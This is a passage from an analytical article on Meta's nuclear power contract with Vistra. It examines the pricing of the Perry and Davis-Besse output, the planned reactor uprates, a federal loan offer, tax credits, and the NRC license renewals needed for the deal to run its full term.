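In the same story, Rob Barnett, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, says nuclear power could cost Meta $141 to $220 per MWh, compared with $50 to $60 for gas, wind or solar. The story gives his range just after discussing what new reactors cost to build. The range is believable for new reactors, but it can't be right for the existing plants' output. Even at $141, and with a generous baseline of $70, Vistra would gain $71 per MWh, or more than $1.2 billion a year, which is more than twice what its own forecast implies.

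Clinton is the closest comparison, since it is also an old reactor with the same customer. But NIRS and *Constellation and Meta PPA*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, both describe Meta as buying only Clinton's clean energy attributes. If so, the $70 that Jefferies estimated is what Constellation receives in total, and Meta pays only the part above market revenue, about $20. In Ohio, Meta pays the full price but receives energy and capacity that it can use or sell. Clinton's $20 should therefore be compared with the $25 to $31 that Vistra gains over its baseline.

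On these estimates, Meta is paying a quarter to a half more for Perry and Davis-Besse than for Clinton. Power companies may have been able to charge more by January 2026 because technology companies were competing for the remaining reactors. Meta may also have accepted a higher price on existing output to get the uprates. Or the difference may not be real, since one figure is a bank's estimate and the other depends on an unknown baseline.

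### What each company gets

If the contract price is fixed or follows a set schedule, it gives Meta a hedge against changes in electricity prices. If PJM prices rose by $20 per MWh, buying 17.5 million MWh a year at the market price would cost about $350 million more annually, and the contract would offset that increase. If prices fell by $20, Meta would miss out on a saving of the same size, on top of any premium it was already paying over the market. The contract protects Meta only up to the amount of electricity it uses in PJM. Anything it buys beyond that is a bet that prices will rise, and the existing output alone is about twice the computing load that Epoch AI projects for Prometheus.

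Meta could also hedge with power from other sources, such as wind. Jefferies thought the Clinton deal cost up to $15 per MWh more than wind contracts in the same region, which implies that Meta could have bought wind power there for about $55 per MWh. Barnett gives three reasons why technology companies pay more for nuclear power: it runs around the clock, its fuel costs are stable, and it helps them meet their climate goals. Once the contract price is fixed, fuel costs are mainly Vistra's concern. The other two reasons matter more to Meta, because nuclear power can match its data centers' constant demand without emitting carbon, and Meta can claim the power as clean if the contract includes the certificates.

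Meta can also easily afford the premium of half a billion dollars a year. Energy Connects reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has pledged to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and its infrastructure by the end of the decade, and considers spending too little a bigger risk than spending too much.

The contract should add 8 to 10 percent to Vistra's cash flow by raising the price it gets for the existing output of Perry and Davis-Besse, even though the two plants make up only about 4 percent of the roughly 50,000 MW it owned by November 2026. The income should also be steadier, since a fall in gas prices would no longer reduce what the plants earn. Vistra's shares rose by as much as 16 percent during the day of the announcement.

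How much Vistra gives up in exchange depends on future power prices. Ryder reports that by November Vistra's chief executive was telling investors that forward prices in PJM had risen. If market revenue rises more than $25 to $31 per MWh above what Vistra assumed in January, the company would have earned more from the existing output by not signing.

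## How the uprates would add 433 MW

To add the 433 MW, one-sixth of the capacity Meta agreed to buy, Vistra has to replace large pieces of equipment at four working reactors and get the NRC's permission to run each one at higher power. It expects to finish the first uprate in 2031 and the last in 2034.

### More heat, or more electricity from the same heat

A nuclear plant's electric output is its heat output multiplied by its efficiency. Perry's reactor produces up to 3,758 MW of heat, and the plant turns 33.7 percent of it, or 1,268 MW, into electricity. The other 2,490 MW leaves through the cooling system as waste heat. Vistra can raise the heat output, the efficiency or both. *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities* (Fidlow, 2026), a study by the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy for Idaho National Laboratory, calls the first a thermal uprate and the second an efficiency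 uprate.

An efficiency uprate produces more electricity without changing the reactor. The owner might install turbine blades that extract more energy from the steam, a generator with smaller losses, or better heat exchangers. Some heat exchangers dry and reheat the steam between the high-pressure and low-pressure turbines, and others warm the water returning to the reactor. The gains are modest, since a full percentage point of extra efficiency at Perry would add only about 38 MW. Getting all of Perry's promised 213 MW this way would require an efficiency of 39.4 percent, far above the usual one-third or so for such reactors.

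Most of the new power therefore has to come from more heat. Operators can easily speed up a chain reaction, for example by withdrawing control rods, but carrying the extra heat away from the fuel is harder, both in normal operation and in an accident. Some fuel rods produce more heat than others, and the hottest reach their safety limits first. Engineers can raise a core's total output by spreading the heat more evenly, so that the cooler rods produce more while the hottest stay within their limits. According to Fidlow, they do this by rearranging the fuel, using new fuel designs, or changing the placement of materials that absorb neutrons early in a fuel cycle and then burn away.

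The rest of the plant then has to handle the extra heat. If Perry's reactor produces 16 percent more heat, roughly 16 percent more steam has to pass through the turbine, and the pumps have to return that much more water. The generator and the transformer that connects it to the grid have to handle more electricity, and the cooling system has to remove more waste heat. Emergency cooling also has to remove more heat, because fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown and gives off more if the reactor was running at higher power.

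### The three classes of uprate

An owner can't raise a reactor's licensed heat output until the NRC approves a change to the license. The owner has to analyze how the plant would behave at the higher power and show that it would remain safe. The NRC's technical and legal staff then review those analyses. Work that improves only efficiency doesn't change the licensed heat output, so it doesn't need this approval.

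The NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* sorts increases in a reactor's heat output into three classes. The table combines the descriptions of those classes with Fidlow's estimates of time and cost and with the review targets in the NRC's *Power Uprate Review Readiness*.

| Class | Usual increase in heat | Main changes | Project time | Cost per kW added | NRC review target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2% | More precise measurement of water flow | 2–3 years | About $1,400 | 6 months |
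| Stretch | Up to about 7% | Instrument settings, using margin in the original design | 5–7 years | Over $3,000 | 9 months |
| Extended | Up to 20% | Turbines, pumps, generators, transformers | Similar to stretch | Similar to stretch | 12 months |

The smallest class of uprate reduces a safety allowance for measurement error. Operators calculate a reactor's heat output largely from the flow of water into it, which they can't measure exactly. Federal rules traditionally required owners to assume in some accident analyses that a reactor was running 2 percent above its licensed power. An owner that can measure the flow more precisely can use a smaller allowance and run the reactor closer to the power level used in those analyses.

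Davis-Besse has already had this kind of uprate. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Approved Power Uprates (1977-2021)*, a table from the industry's trade group, lists a 1.6 percent increase there in 2008, worth 45 MW of heat, which raised the limit from 2,772 MW to the present 2,817 MW. The analysis had to cover almost the same power before and after the change, 2,827 MW with the old 2 percent allowance and 2,828 MW with a 0.4 percent allowance on the new limit. Vistra can't recover that margin again, so it has to make physical changes to get more from Davis-Besse.

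A stretch uprate raises a reactor's power within the range its designers analyzed. In principle, the owner mostly has to adjust instrument settings. Fidlow says that in practice these projects often need significant equipment changes too, so they can take as long as extended uprates and cost as much per kilowatt.

### What Vistra plans at each reactor

Vistra's promised additions equal 16.8 percent of Perry's present electric capacity, 8.8 percent of Davis-Besse's and 7.5 percent of Beaver Valley's. The NRC classifies uprates by the increase in licensed heat output, which can rise by a smaller percentage than electric output if the owner also makes the plant more efficient. If heat and electric output rose by the same percentage, Perry and Davis-Besse would need extended uprates, and Beaver Valley would be close to the line between stretch and extended.

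The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates*, updated in March 2026, roughly shows the difference. It lists the applications that owners have voluntarily said they plan to file, with the total added heat for each year. Vistra's is the only application in each of 2029, 2031 and 2032, so those totals are the added heat at three of its reactors.

| Reactor | Added electricity | Added heat | Planned application | Likely completion |
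|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | 213 MW (16.8%) | 598 MW (15.9%) | Third quarter of 2029 | 2031 |
| Beaver Valley 2 | About 70 MW (7.5%) | Unknown | Third quarter of 2030 | 2032 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | About 70 MW (7.5%) | 200 MW (6.9%) | Third quarter of 2031 | 2033 |
| Davis-Besse | 80 MW (8.8%) | 197 MW (7.0%) | Third quarter of 2032 | 2034 |

The table splits Beaver Valley's 140 MW evenly between its two nearly identical reactors, but Vistra has not confirmed that split. The completion dates after Perry's assume that Vistra finishes the uprates in the order it plans to file for them.

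At Perry's present efficiency, 598 MW of extra heat would yield about 202 MW of electricity, 11 MW less than Vistra promised. The shortfall is about 16 MW at Davis-Besse and 5 MW at Beaver Valley 1. Vistra presumably expects better turbines and other equipment to make up the difference. If so, higher efficiency would account for about a fifth of the gain at Davis-Besse and much less elsewhere. These figures are rough because Vistra's plans may change before it files and the electric ratings depend on the season.

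The NRC lists all four uprates as extended, even though the added heat at Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley 1 is at or just under 7 percent. This is likely because they need major new equipment, which stretch uprates are supposed to manage without. So Vistra will probably have to replace heavy machinery at every plant. The official target for reviewing each application is a year.

### Why Perry can gain the most

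Perry would supply almost half of the 433 MW, partly because it is the only boiling water reactor of the four. The other three are pressurized water reactors, which make steam in large heat exchangers called steam generators. An uprate sends more heat through these, and if they can't handle it, the owner has to replace them. That is a major project because steam generators are part of the plant's safety equipment. Fidlow calls such replacements the "pinch-point" that often limits uprates at pressurized water reactors.

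Uprates are also easier to license for boiling water reactors. The NRC accepted General Electric's generic guidance for raising their heat output to 20 percent above the original license without major changes to the reactor's own systems. Owners of pressurized water reactors have no equivalent and have often stopped at around 10 percent. On average, according to Fidlow, American boiling water reactors now run at 114 percent of their original licensed heat and pressurized water reactors at 105 percent. Another reason boiling water reactors took an early lead is that they started with more spare margin, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *New plant from old*.

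The NRC first licensed Perry for 3,579 MW of heat and allowed a 5 percent increase in 2000, well below the average for its type. Another 598 MW would take it to 4,356 MW, about 22 percent above the original license and slightly beyond the 20 percent that the generic guidance covers. Vistra may need extra analysis to justify the last part of the increase, or it may choose a smaller one. Fidlow reports that reactor vendors think boiling water reactors could eventually reach 30 percent above their original power, though this would require changes to fuel, safety analysis and more of the plant's equipment.

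Beaver Valley has less room for an increase. Each of its reactors had an 8 percent uprate in 2006, which added 211 MW of heat, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. Adding another 200 MW of heat at unit 1 would bring it to 3,100 MW, at least 15 percent above its original limit. Most pressurized water reactors have gained less than that, though the Ginna reactor in New York State gained 16.8 percent in 2006. Davis-Besse has had only its 1.6 percent increase and would end up about 9 percent above its original limit.

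Perry's steam goes straight to the turbine, so a large metal structure above the core, called a steam dryer, first removes water droplets from it. Faster steam can make the dryer vibrate and crack. Fidlow says extended uprates at boiling water reactors generally require a new one.

### How earlier uprates turned out

American reactor owners have plenty of experience with uprates, but most of it is old. The NRC has approved 172, which added about 8,000 MW of electric capacity. Only 34 were extended uprates, but they accounted for half the added power. By Fidlow's totals, the average extended uprate added about 360 MW of heat, so Perry's would be about two-thirds larger than average. The NRC hasn't approved an extended or stretch uprate since 2017.

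Some of the approved uprates went badly. At Quad Cities in Illinois, the NRC approved power increases of nearly 18 percent in 2001. The stronger steam flow cracked the steam dryers. The owner, Exelon, had to run the reactors at their old power for long periods until it replaced the dryers. Metal from a broken dryer can also damage other parts of the plant.

Plumer and Elliott (2026), in *A New Trend in Nuclear Energy*, quote Koroush Shirvan, a nuclear engineer at MIT, who has high confidence in the safety of uprated plants but says some have run into operating difficulties. If higher power wears out equipment faster, the plant may have to shut down more often for maintenance. They link to reporting on a $360 million complaint by public officials against the power company Entergy over the output of its Grand Gulf reactor in Mississippi, which Entergy uprated in 2012. Grand Gulf is a useful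 comparison for Perry because both are General Electric boiling water reactors of the same generation.

A small drop in reliability can cancel much of the gain from an uprate. Perry's uprate should raise its average output by about 196 MW if the reactor keeps averaging 92 percent of its maximum output. If that figure fell to 87 percent, the gain would shrink to about 122 MW. At 79 percent, Perry would produce about as much electricity as it did before the uprate.

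A plant may also earn nothing while the equipment is being installed. James Krellenstein, whose company Alva Energy sells a faster method, told Plumer and Elliott that plants often have to stop for months while workers replace turbines and generators. He has a commercial interest in stressing this, but each extra month offline at Perry would lose about 0.9 million MWh, roughly what the uprate would add in six months. Owners can limit the loss by spreading the work over several refueling shutdowns.

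Delays and cancellations have been common too. At Monticello in Minnesota, Xcel Energy applied for an extended uprate in 2008 and waited five years for approval. Xcel combined the uprate with work to extend the plant's life, and the cost of the whole program roughly doubled, to more than $600 million. In 2013 Exelon canceled planned extended uprates at its LaSalle and Limerick plants because power prices had become too low to justify them. Even small projects can fail. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in January 2004 the NRC approved an increase of 24 MW of heat at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, then reversed the approval in May after the supplier found that the new flow meter might not be accurate enough.

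Vistra's contract should protect the company from the kind of fall in power prices that stopped the LaSalle and Limerick uprates, at least if Meta's price is fixed or follows a set schedule. The contract would protect it much less from cracked equipment or slow regulators.

### The federal loan

On 5 October 2026, the US Department of Energy conditionally committed to lend Vistra up to $4.2 billion, much of the money needed for uprates and modernization at Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley (*Energy Department Announces $4.2 Billion Investment to Boost Nuclear Power*, 2026). The projects would add 433 MW, the same figure as in Meta's contract, and support running the plants for 20 years beyond their existing licenses. The offer also includes an option to finance future uprates at Comanche Peak in Texas.

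The department's commitment is weaker than its headline implies, because Vistra must meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions before the department signs final loan documents and pays out any money. Neither side appears to have announced a closing by 5 December, but that isn't yet a bad sign, because a gap between the offer and the final loan is normal. The department committed to and closed its loan to Constellation, for restarting a reactor in Pennsylvania, at the same time. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania* describes that project as the first under the Trump administration to do so.

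Dividing $4.2 billion by 433 MW gives $9,700 per kilowatt. That would be very expensive for an uprate.

| Project | Amount | Added capacity | Amount per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal loan offer to Vistra | Up to $4.2 billion | 433 MW | $9,700 |
| Federal loan offer to Constellation | Up to $5 billion | 1,100 MW | $4,500 |
| Constellation's spending under its Google contract | Over $4.3 billion | 890 MW | $4,800 |

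*DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan* (Patel, 2026) reports the Constellation loan offer, and the Google figures come from Plumer and Elliott. The two projects probably overlap, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence, and Constellation's spending includes some refurbishment. Still, both figures are about half the Vistra figure, and the low end of Fidlow's estimate for extended uprates is even lower, at a little over $3,000 per kilowatt.

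Vistra's figure is so high mainly because the loan covers more than the uprates. The department says the projects would "preserve" nearly 4,000 MW of existing capacity and add 433 MW. An old plant needs new pumps, controls and other parts to run for another 20 years, even if its output never rises. If Vistra's uprates cost $4,800 per kilowatt, as in the Google contract, they would cost $2.1 billion in total. The other $2.1 billion would be about $520 per kilowatt of the three plants' existing capacity, which is a plausible price for modernizing them.

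Vistra's profit forecast also suggests that the uprates cost well under $4.2 billion. By the earlier estimate, they should add $270 million to $378 million a year to Vistra's earnings. Over 20 years, before taxes and tax credits, a $4.2 billion investment would then return only about 3 to 6 percent a year, while Vistra expects about 15 percent on its own money. Cheap borrowing can't make up a difference that large, because it raises the owner's return only when the project earns more than the interest rate. On $2.1 billion, the same earnings would return 11 to 17 percent a year.

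All the work could cost more than $4.2 billion, since lenders usually expect borrowers to put in some of their own money. Neither the department nor Vistra has published a budget that separates the uprates from the rest of the work.

### Tax credits for the added output

Vistra may also be able to claim a federal tax credit for the uprates. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created two credits for new clean electricity, and an existing nuclear plant can qualify for added capacity that enters service after 2024. The owner can claim only one. The production credit is worth roughly $30 per MWh for ten years and covers only the additional electricity. The investment credit is worth 30 percent of the eligible cost. To receive either amount, the project must meet wage and apprenticeship rules.

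The uprates should produce 3.5 million MWh a year, which would make the production credit worth about $105 million annually, or a little over $1 billion over ten years. The investment credit would be worth less, about $630 million if the eligible cost were $2.1 billion, but Vistra would receive it sooner. A separate credit for existing reactors' output expires after 2032, when two of the four uprates should still be unfinished.

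The Nuclear Energy Institute (2024) complained that uprate projects had been delayed because the Treasury hadn't finished its guidance on these rules. The Treasury issued final rules in January 2025. Six months later, Congress ended the credits early for wind and solar but kept them at full value for nuclear projects that begin construction by the end of 2033. Vistra expects to start spending on its uprates in 2026, so it should have time to qualify, although the rules that define when construction begins could matter for Davis-Besse, the last plant due to be uprated.

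Vistra does not say in its 8-K which tax credit, if any, it plans to claim. It bases its expected return on an "after-tax spend profile", so it has accounted for some tax effects. If those include a credit, taxpayers would be helping to pay for Meta's power through both the credit and the loan.

### The schedule and the ways out

Vistra had not filed any of the four applications when the NRC updated its list in March 2026, and it didn't plan to file the first until 2029. If the NRC meets its 12-month target, Perry would have its approval in the third quarter of 2030, which leaves some time, but not much, before a start in 2031. The target for extended uprates used to be 18 months, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2025), and the NRC's *Powering Up* says the new targets are much shorter than past reviews. A repeat of Monticello's five-year wait would delay Perry's uprate until at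 least late 2034.

Such a long wait is less likely now. The NRC has set up core teams of reviewers to work on one uprate after another, and plans to focus on the parts of each application that need the closest attention. Owners expect to file more than 20 applications before Perry's. By 2029 the NRC's staff should therefore have more experience with uprates, and Vistra can learn from other companies' mistakes.

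Those same projects will compete with Vistra for equipment. Fidlow lists turbines, generators, transformers and steam dryers among the parts with long delivery times, and partly blames a nuclear supply industry that has shrunk for lack of orders. Vistra will probably have to order some of these parts before it knows whether the NRC will approve its application. A late part can cause a much longer delay, because workers can install most of this equipment only while the reactor is shut down. If parts for Davis-Besse arrived too late for a planned refueling shutdown in 2034, Vistra would have to wait for the next one in 2036 or schedule an extra shutdown.

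Vistra's spending plan follows the same timetable. In its 8-K, the company expects to spend less than 20 percent of the total before the end of 2028. For uprates costing $2.1 billion, that would be less than $420 million over three years. Vistra said it was still finalizing the amounts and timing. In February, its chief executive said the company would probably focus on uprates after 2028, World Nuclear News reports.

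As a result, Vistra could still abandon the uprates in 2028 without having spent most of the money. The contract may allow this in some cases. Vistra warned investors in the 8-K that its ability to complete the uprates on the agreed terms and schedule would be subject to "various conditions, milestones, and termination rights in certain circumstances."

Vistra has not disclosed what the milestones are or which company can terminate. The milestones could include filing an application by a certain date, getting the NRC's approval or ordering the main equipment. Meta would want a right to terminate if the power came years late, and Vistra would want one if the cost rose too far or the NRC refused approval. The rights may also differ between reactors, since Vistra plans to do the four uprates in separate years.

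The companies also haven't disclosed whether a failed uprate would affect the rest of the sale. By the time Perry's uprate is due, Meta is expected to have been paying for the reactor's existing output for more than four years. If Meta agreed to pay more for that output to get the uprates, it would probably have asked for a lower price or other compensation if the uprates never arrived. Without such a term, Vistra could fail to deliver the uprates and still collect Meta's payments for Perry and Davis-Besse.

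## What the deal means for the reactors' licenses

Vistra would finish uprating Beaver Valley 1 in about 2033 and Davis-Besse in 2034, but their licenses expire in 2036 and 2037. Neither uprate makes much sense unless the reactors can run past those dates, and only the NRC can permit that.

A power contract can give an owner a reason to keep a plant open, but how long the plant can legally run depends on its license. The companies' announcements blurred this distinction. World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear* (2026) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, as saying the company's nuclear projects would "extend the life of three existing nuclear plants". American reactors start with 40-year licenses, which the NRC can renew for 20 years at a time. It has already renewed the licenses of all four reactors in the deal once, extending them to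 60 years. To run the reactors for 80 years, Vistra needs a second extension, which the NRC calls a subsequent license renewal.

The Meta contract did not prompt any of the reactors' first license renewals. The last of these was Perry's, on 7 July 2025, according to the NRC's *Perry Nuclear Power Plant, Unit 1; License Renewal and Record of Decision* (2025). The application dated from July 2023 (Federal Register, 2025), before Vistra had completed its purchase of the plant. Perry's original license would have expired in 2026, the year Vistra was due to start selling the plant's output to Meta.

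### How the contract compares with the licenses

| Output sold to Meta | Expected start | Present license expires | Years of delivery before expiry | Expiry after a subsequent renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry, existing | December 2026 | 2046 | About 20 | 2066 |
| Davis-Besse, existing | December 2027 | 2037 | 9–10 | 2057 |
| Perry, uprate | 2031 | 2046 | About 15 | 2066 |
| Beaver Valley 2, uprate | 2032 | 2047 | About 15 | 2067 |
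| Beaver Valley 1, uprate | 2033 | 2036 | About 3 | 2056 |
| Davis-Besse, uprate | 2034 | 2037 | About 3 | 2057 |

The expiry years come from Vistra. The start dates for the last three uprates are the earlier estimates.

Davis-Besse has the largest gap, since a full 20-year sale of its existing output would run about ten years past its license. Running at 92 percent of its maximum, the reactor would produce about 73 million MWh in those ten years. Meta would pay $5.5 billion to $7.3 billion for that power at the estimated price of $75 to $100 per MWh. Perry's existing output has almost no gap, since its 20-year sale would end in the same year as its license.

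The share of the electricity that requires subsequent renewals depends on the contract's undisclosed end date. If each delivery has its own 20-year term, about a quarter of the electricity would come after the current licenses expire. If all deliveries end in December 2046, about a fifth would. In either case, Davis-Besse accounts for at least four-fifths of that share. Subsequent renewals at all four reactors would cover every delivery, because the last deliveries would end in 2054 at the latest and the earliest of the new licenses would expire in 2056.

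### What the NRC reviews

A renewal application goes through a safety review and an environmental review. For the safety review, the NRC assumes that its everyday oversight already keeps a plant acceptably safe, except possibly from damage caused by aging. The review therefore concentrates on components that have no moving parts and that the owner doesn't replace on a schedule, according to the NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Process*. These include the reactor vessel, the steam generators, the pipes and the buildings designed to survive earthquakes. The owner has to list these components, work out how each could deteriorate, and show how it will find and manage the damage.

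The owner also has to revisit old calculations that assumed a 40-year life. An engineer in the 1970s might have calculated whether a pipe could survive 40 years of heating and cooling. To get a longer license, the owner must show that the old calculation still holds, redo it for the longer period, or explain how it will manage the aging the calculation was meant to cover.

The reactor vessel, the thick steel container around the fuel, gets the closest attention. Over decades, neutrons from the fuel make the steel brittle, so it is more likely to crack during a sudden cooldown, such as when emergency systems inject cold water. Operators track the change by placing small steel samples inside the vessel and later removing them for testing. Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026) calls the containers for these samples surveillance capsules.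 Owners have replaced many steam generators, but replacing a vessel would be so difficult and expensive that a bad test result could permanently close a plant.

The uprates make this part of the review harder, because a reactor that produces more heat also produces more neutrons. Vistra plans to apply to renew each reactor's license two or three years before it applies for that reactor's uprate, so it will have to either allow for the higher power in its first vessel calculations or redo them later.

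The environmental review covers the effects of another 20 years of operation. The NRC uses a generic environmental statement, with a supplement for each site, to avoid studying the same issues at every plant. It publishes a draft of each supplement and takes public comments before making a recommendation.

This shortcut caused the biggest setback so far for subsequent renewals. In February 2022, the NRC's commissioners ruled that the 2013 generic statement the staff had been using didn't consider operation from 60 to 80 years. The ruling affected six plants, including Turkey Point in Florida and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which already had their subsequent renewals. The reactors had not failed any test. *Relicensing U.S. commercial nuclear power stations*, by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, credits the ruling to appeals by the group and its allies. The NRC published a new generic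 statement in August 2024, and Turkey Point and Peach Bottom are now back on the list of plants with 80-year licenses.

In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's generic analysis of severe accidents for license renewals (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). Vistra will probably benefit from the ruling, but opponents can still challenge the plant-specific parts of an application, and they have many grounds to do so at Davis-Besse.

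### Davis-Besse's record

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in a pressurized water reactor, had leaked through cracks in a nozzle that carries a control rod through the lid, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and depended on its emergency systems to keep the fuel from overheating.

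The NRC had missed a chance to find the damage earlier. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor for inspection by the end of the year, because similar reactors had cracked nozzles. They then agreed to let the owner, FirstEnergy, keep it running until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the staff had made that decision largely to limit the financial effect on FirstEnergy.

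Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. In 2005 the NRC fined FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine up to then. In 2006 the subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid and their inspections of it.

FirstEnergy replaced the lid, then replaced it again in 2011 after the replacement's nozzles cracked. To bring in the new lid, workers had to cut through the shield building, a concrete cylinder about two and a half feet thick that surrounds the reactor's steel containment. They found cracks inside the concrete, running parallel to the outer surface. FirstEnergy concluded that a blizzard in 1978 had driven moisture into the wall, which had no weatherproof coating, and that the moisture froze and split the concrete. The company coated the building in 2012, but inspections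 over the next two years showed that some cracks were still growing.

Groups opposed to nuclear power tried to raise the cracks in Davis-Besse's first license renewal. They argued that the weakened building might not withstand an earthquake or an accident, and that FirstEnergy's plan to monitor it was inadequate. The NRC's licensing board refused to hold a hearing on the issue. The NRC's staff concluded that the building could still perform its function, and the agency renewed the license in December 2015, with continued inspections.

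The damaged lid is long gone, and Vistra has owned the plant only since 2024. But FirstEnergy overlooked signs of the leak for years, and that history still matters for a subsequent renewal because a renewed license depends heavily on the owner to look for damage and report it honestly. The shield building is a more direct concern because it is still there and would be very hard to replace. Vistra would have to show that the concrete can last until 2057, 20 years longer than the NRC has already accepted. The NRC's earlier decision suggests that the cracks alone won't stop a renewal, but further growth would make Vistra's case harder.

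### How long approval takes

A review used to take about two to four years. The NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications* gives dates for the seven plants that had completed the process by July 2025. The time from application to license ranged from 20 months for Peach Bottom to 48 months for North Anna in Virginia. The 2022 ruling explains much of this range, since the reviews it interrupted included both that took longer than three years.

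More recent reviews have been much quicker. An executive order set a target of 12 months, and the Robinson plant in South Carolina met it in April 2026. Hatch in Georgia did so in June, according to World Nuclear News' *Georgia nuclear power plant cleared for 80-year operating life* (2026). The 12 months start when the NRC accepts an application as complete, so Hatch's approval came about 13 months after its owner applied.

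The NRC's *License Renewal Progress*, updated in September 2026, still describes a goal of 18 months. It attributes the faster pace to closer scrutiny of the issues that matter most for safety, more use of earlier reviews, and artificial intelligence to streamline written safety evaluations. The NRC says it hasn't lowered its standards, but that is difficult for outsiders to check. A faster schedule could also leave a plant's opponents less time to study an application.

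By June 2026, 25 of the country's 94 commercial reactors had received subsequent renewals, according to the Department of Energy's *THE 80 CLUB* (2026). Joule Post gives the same count in late November. The 25 reactors are at the same 13 plants that the NRC's July 2025 list showed as approved or under review, so the NRC has approved every application on that list.

The NRC has approved operation to 80 years for reactors similar to three of Vistra's. The three reactors at Oconee in South Carolina, approved in March 2025, are Babcock & Wilcox designs like Davis-Besse. Several others, including Robinson, are Westinghouse reactors of the same general type as Beaver Valley's two. Perry has no close match because its design is newer than that of any boiling water reactor approved to run that long. No American reactor has yet reached 60 years of operation.

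### Vistra's plans to apply

In November 2024, 14 months before the Meta deal, Vistra first told the NRC that it planned two applications for subsequent license renewal, both for 2028. Vice president David Kruegel (2024) described the plans in *Notice of Intent to Pursue Subsequent License Renewal Applications* and asked the NRC not to name the plants.

On 14 January 2026, five days after the Meta announcement, *Notice of Intent to Pursue Subsequent License Renewal Applications* (Kruegel, 2026) replaced an earlier letter that had not named the plants. The new letter names them, adds a third plant, and sets new dates.

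| Plant | Planned application | Latest date for automatic protection | Decision if review takes 12–18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | July–September 2027 | 2041 | 2028 to early 2029 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | July–September 2028 | 2031 | 2029 to early 2030 |
| Beaver Valley 2 | July–September 2028 | 2042 | 2029 to early 2030 |
| Davis-Besse | July–September 2029 | 2032 | 2030 to early 2031 |

Under the federal rule in the eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application*, a license automatically stays in force until the NRC makes a final decision, provided the owner files a sufficient application at least five years before the license expires. Indian Point 2 in New York kept running under this rule after its license's original expiry date in September 2013. Vistra could file more than two years late for Beaver Valley 1 or Davis-Besse and still qualify. Even if the NRC took four years to review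 Davis-Besse's application, as it did with North Anna's, it would decide in 2033, well before the license expires.

Perry's previous owner filed for the first renewal only about three years before the original license was due to expire, too late for the rule to protect the plant automatically. Vistra now plans to file for Perry's subsequent renewal about 19 years before it needs one, close to the earliest date the NRC allows. Kruegel doesn't explain why Perry goes first when two of the other reactors need renewals much sooner. One likely reason is that Perry is also first in line for an uprate. Vistra can also reuse recent work from the first renewal.

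Vistra said in January that with the Meta agreements it "will now begin planning" for extensions at all three plants, but its 2024 letter had already given notice for two of them. Only the third plant was new, and the letters don't show which one it was. If it was Davis-Besse, the Meta contract may have changed Vistra's plans for the reactor where a renewal matters most to the sale. If Davis-Besse was in the original notice, its application has been delayed by at least six months.

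Neither letter is a renewal application. The NRC asks owners for such notices so that it can plan its staff and budget, and Kruegel ended both letters by saying they contained no new regulatory commitments. In July 2026, Vistra also asked the NRC for more time between some inspections of the old reactor vessel at Beaver Valley 1, but that request isn't a renewal filing either (Kristophel 2026, *Request to Extend Certain Reactor Vessel Inspections From 20 to 22 Years*).

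### How firmly Vistra is committed

Vistra said in its announcement that the contracts "provide certainty for Vistra to pursue" subsequent renewals, which "would" add 20 years to each license. This wording describes an opportunity and an intention to renew, but not a promise. Vistra's chief executive went further, saying the agreements "ensure" that the plants will keep operating for decades. No contract with a customer can ensure that, because the NRC could refuse to renew the licenses.

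In the 8-K, Vistra doesn't list license renewal among the terms of the sale. It mentions extensions only when explaining the cost of the uprates, which includes some work it "expected to otherwise make prior to seeking future license extensions". This suggests that Vistra already planned to seek extensions, but doesn't oblige it to.

Vistra can't legally run Davis-Besse after 2037 on its present license unless it has a timely renewal application pending, so a 20-year sale has to account for a possible shutdown. The undisclosed contract may require Vistra to make a reasonable effort to renew the license, let deliveries from Davis-Besse end when the license does, or let Vistra supply the missing power from other plants. Only the first would oblige Vistra to seek renewal, though a duty to supply replacement power would make failing to renew expensive.

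The income from Meta's contract gives Vistra a stronger reason to renew than its public statements do. By the earlier estimates, the contract adds $180 million to $230 million a year to the value of Davis-Besse's existing output, and Vistra can collect that after 2037 only if the reactor is still running.

The uprates at Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley 1 also suggest that Vistra expects to run the reactors past their current licenses. At $4,800 per kilowatt, the 80 MW at Davis-Besse would cost about $380 million. It would add roughly $50 million to $70 million a year to Vistra's earnings, or about $150 million to $210 million in the three years before the license expires. At Beaver Valley 1, about 70 MW would cost around $340 million and earn $130 million to $180 million in three years. Vistra would therefore lose a large part of both investments if the licenses were not extended.

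Vistra will probably know whether it has the renewals before it applies for these two uprates in 2031 and 2032. If the NRC refuses the renewals or Vistra does not apply for them, Vistra would probably cancel the uprates, and Meta would lose about 150 of the 433 new megawatts. The uprates at Perry and Beaver Valley 2 depend less on renewal because they would have about 15 years to pay for themselves under the present licenses.

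Even renewal wouldn't guarantee that the plants stay open, because a license permits an owner to run a reactor but doesn't require it. FirstEnergy's power subsidiary announced in 2018 that it would close Davis-Besse, less than three years after the NRC licensed the reactor to run until 2037.

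## Would the reactors have closed without Meta?

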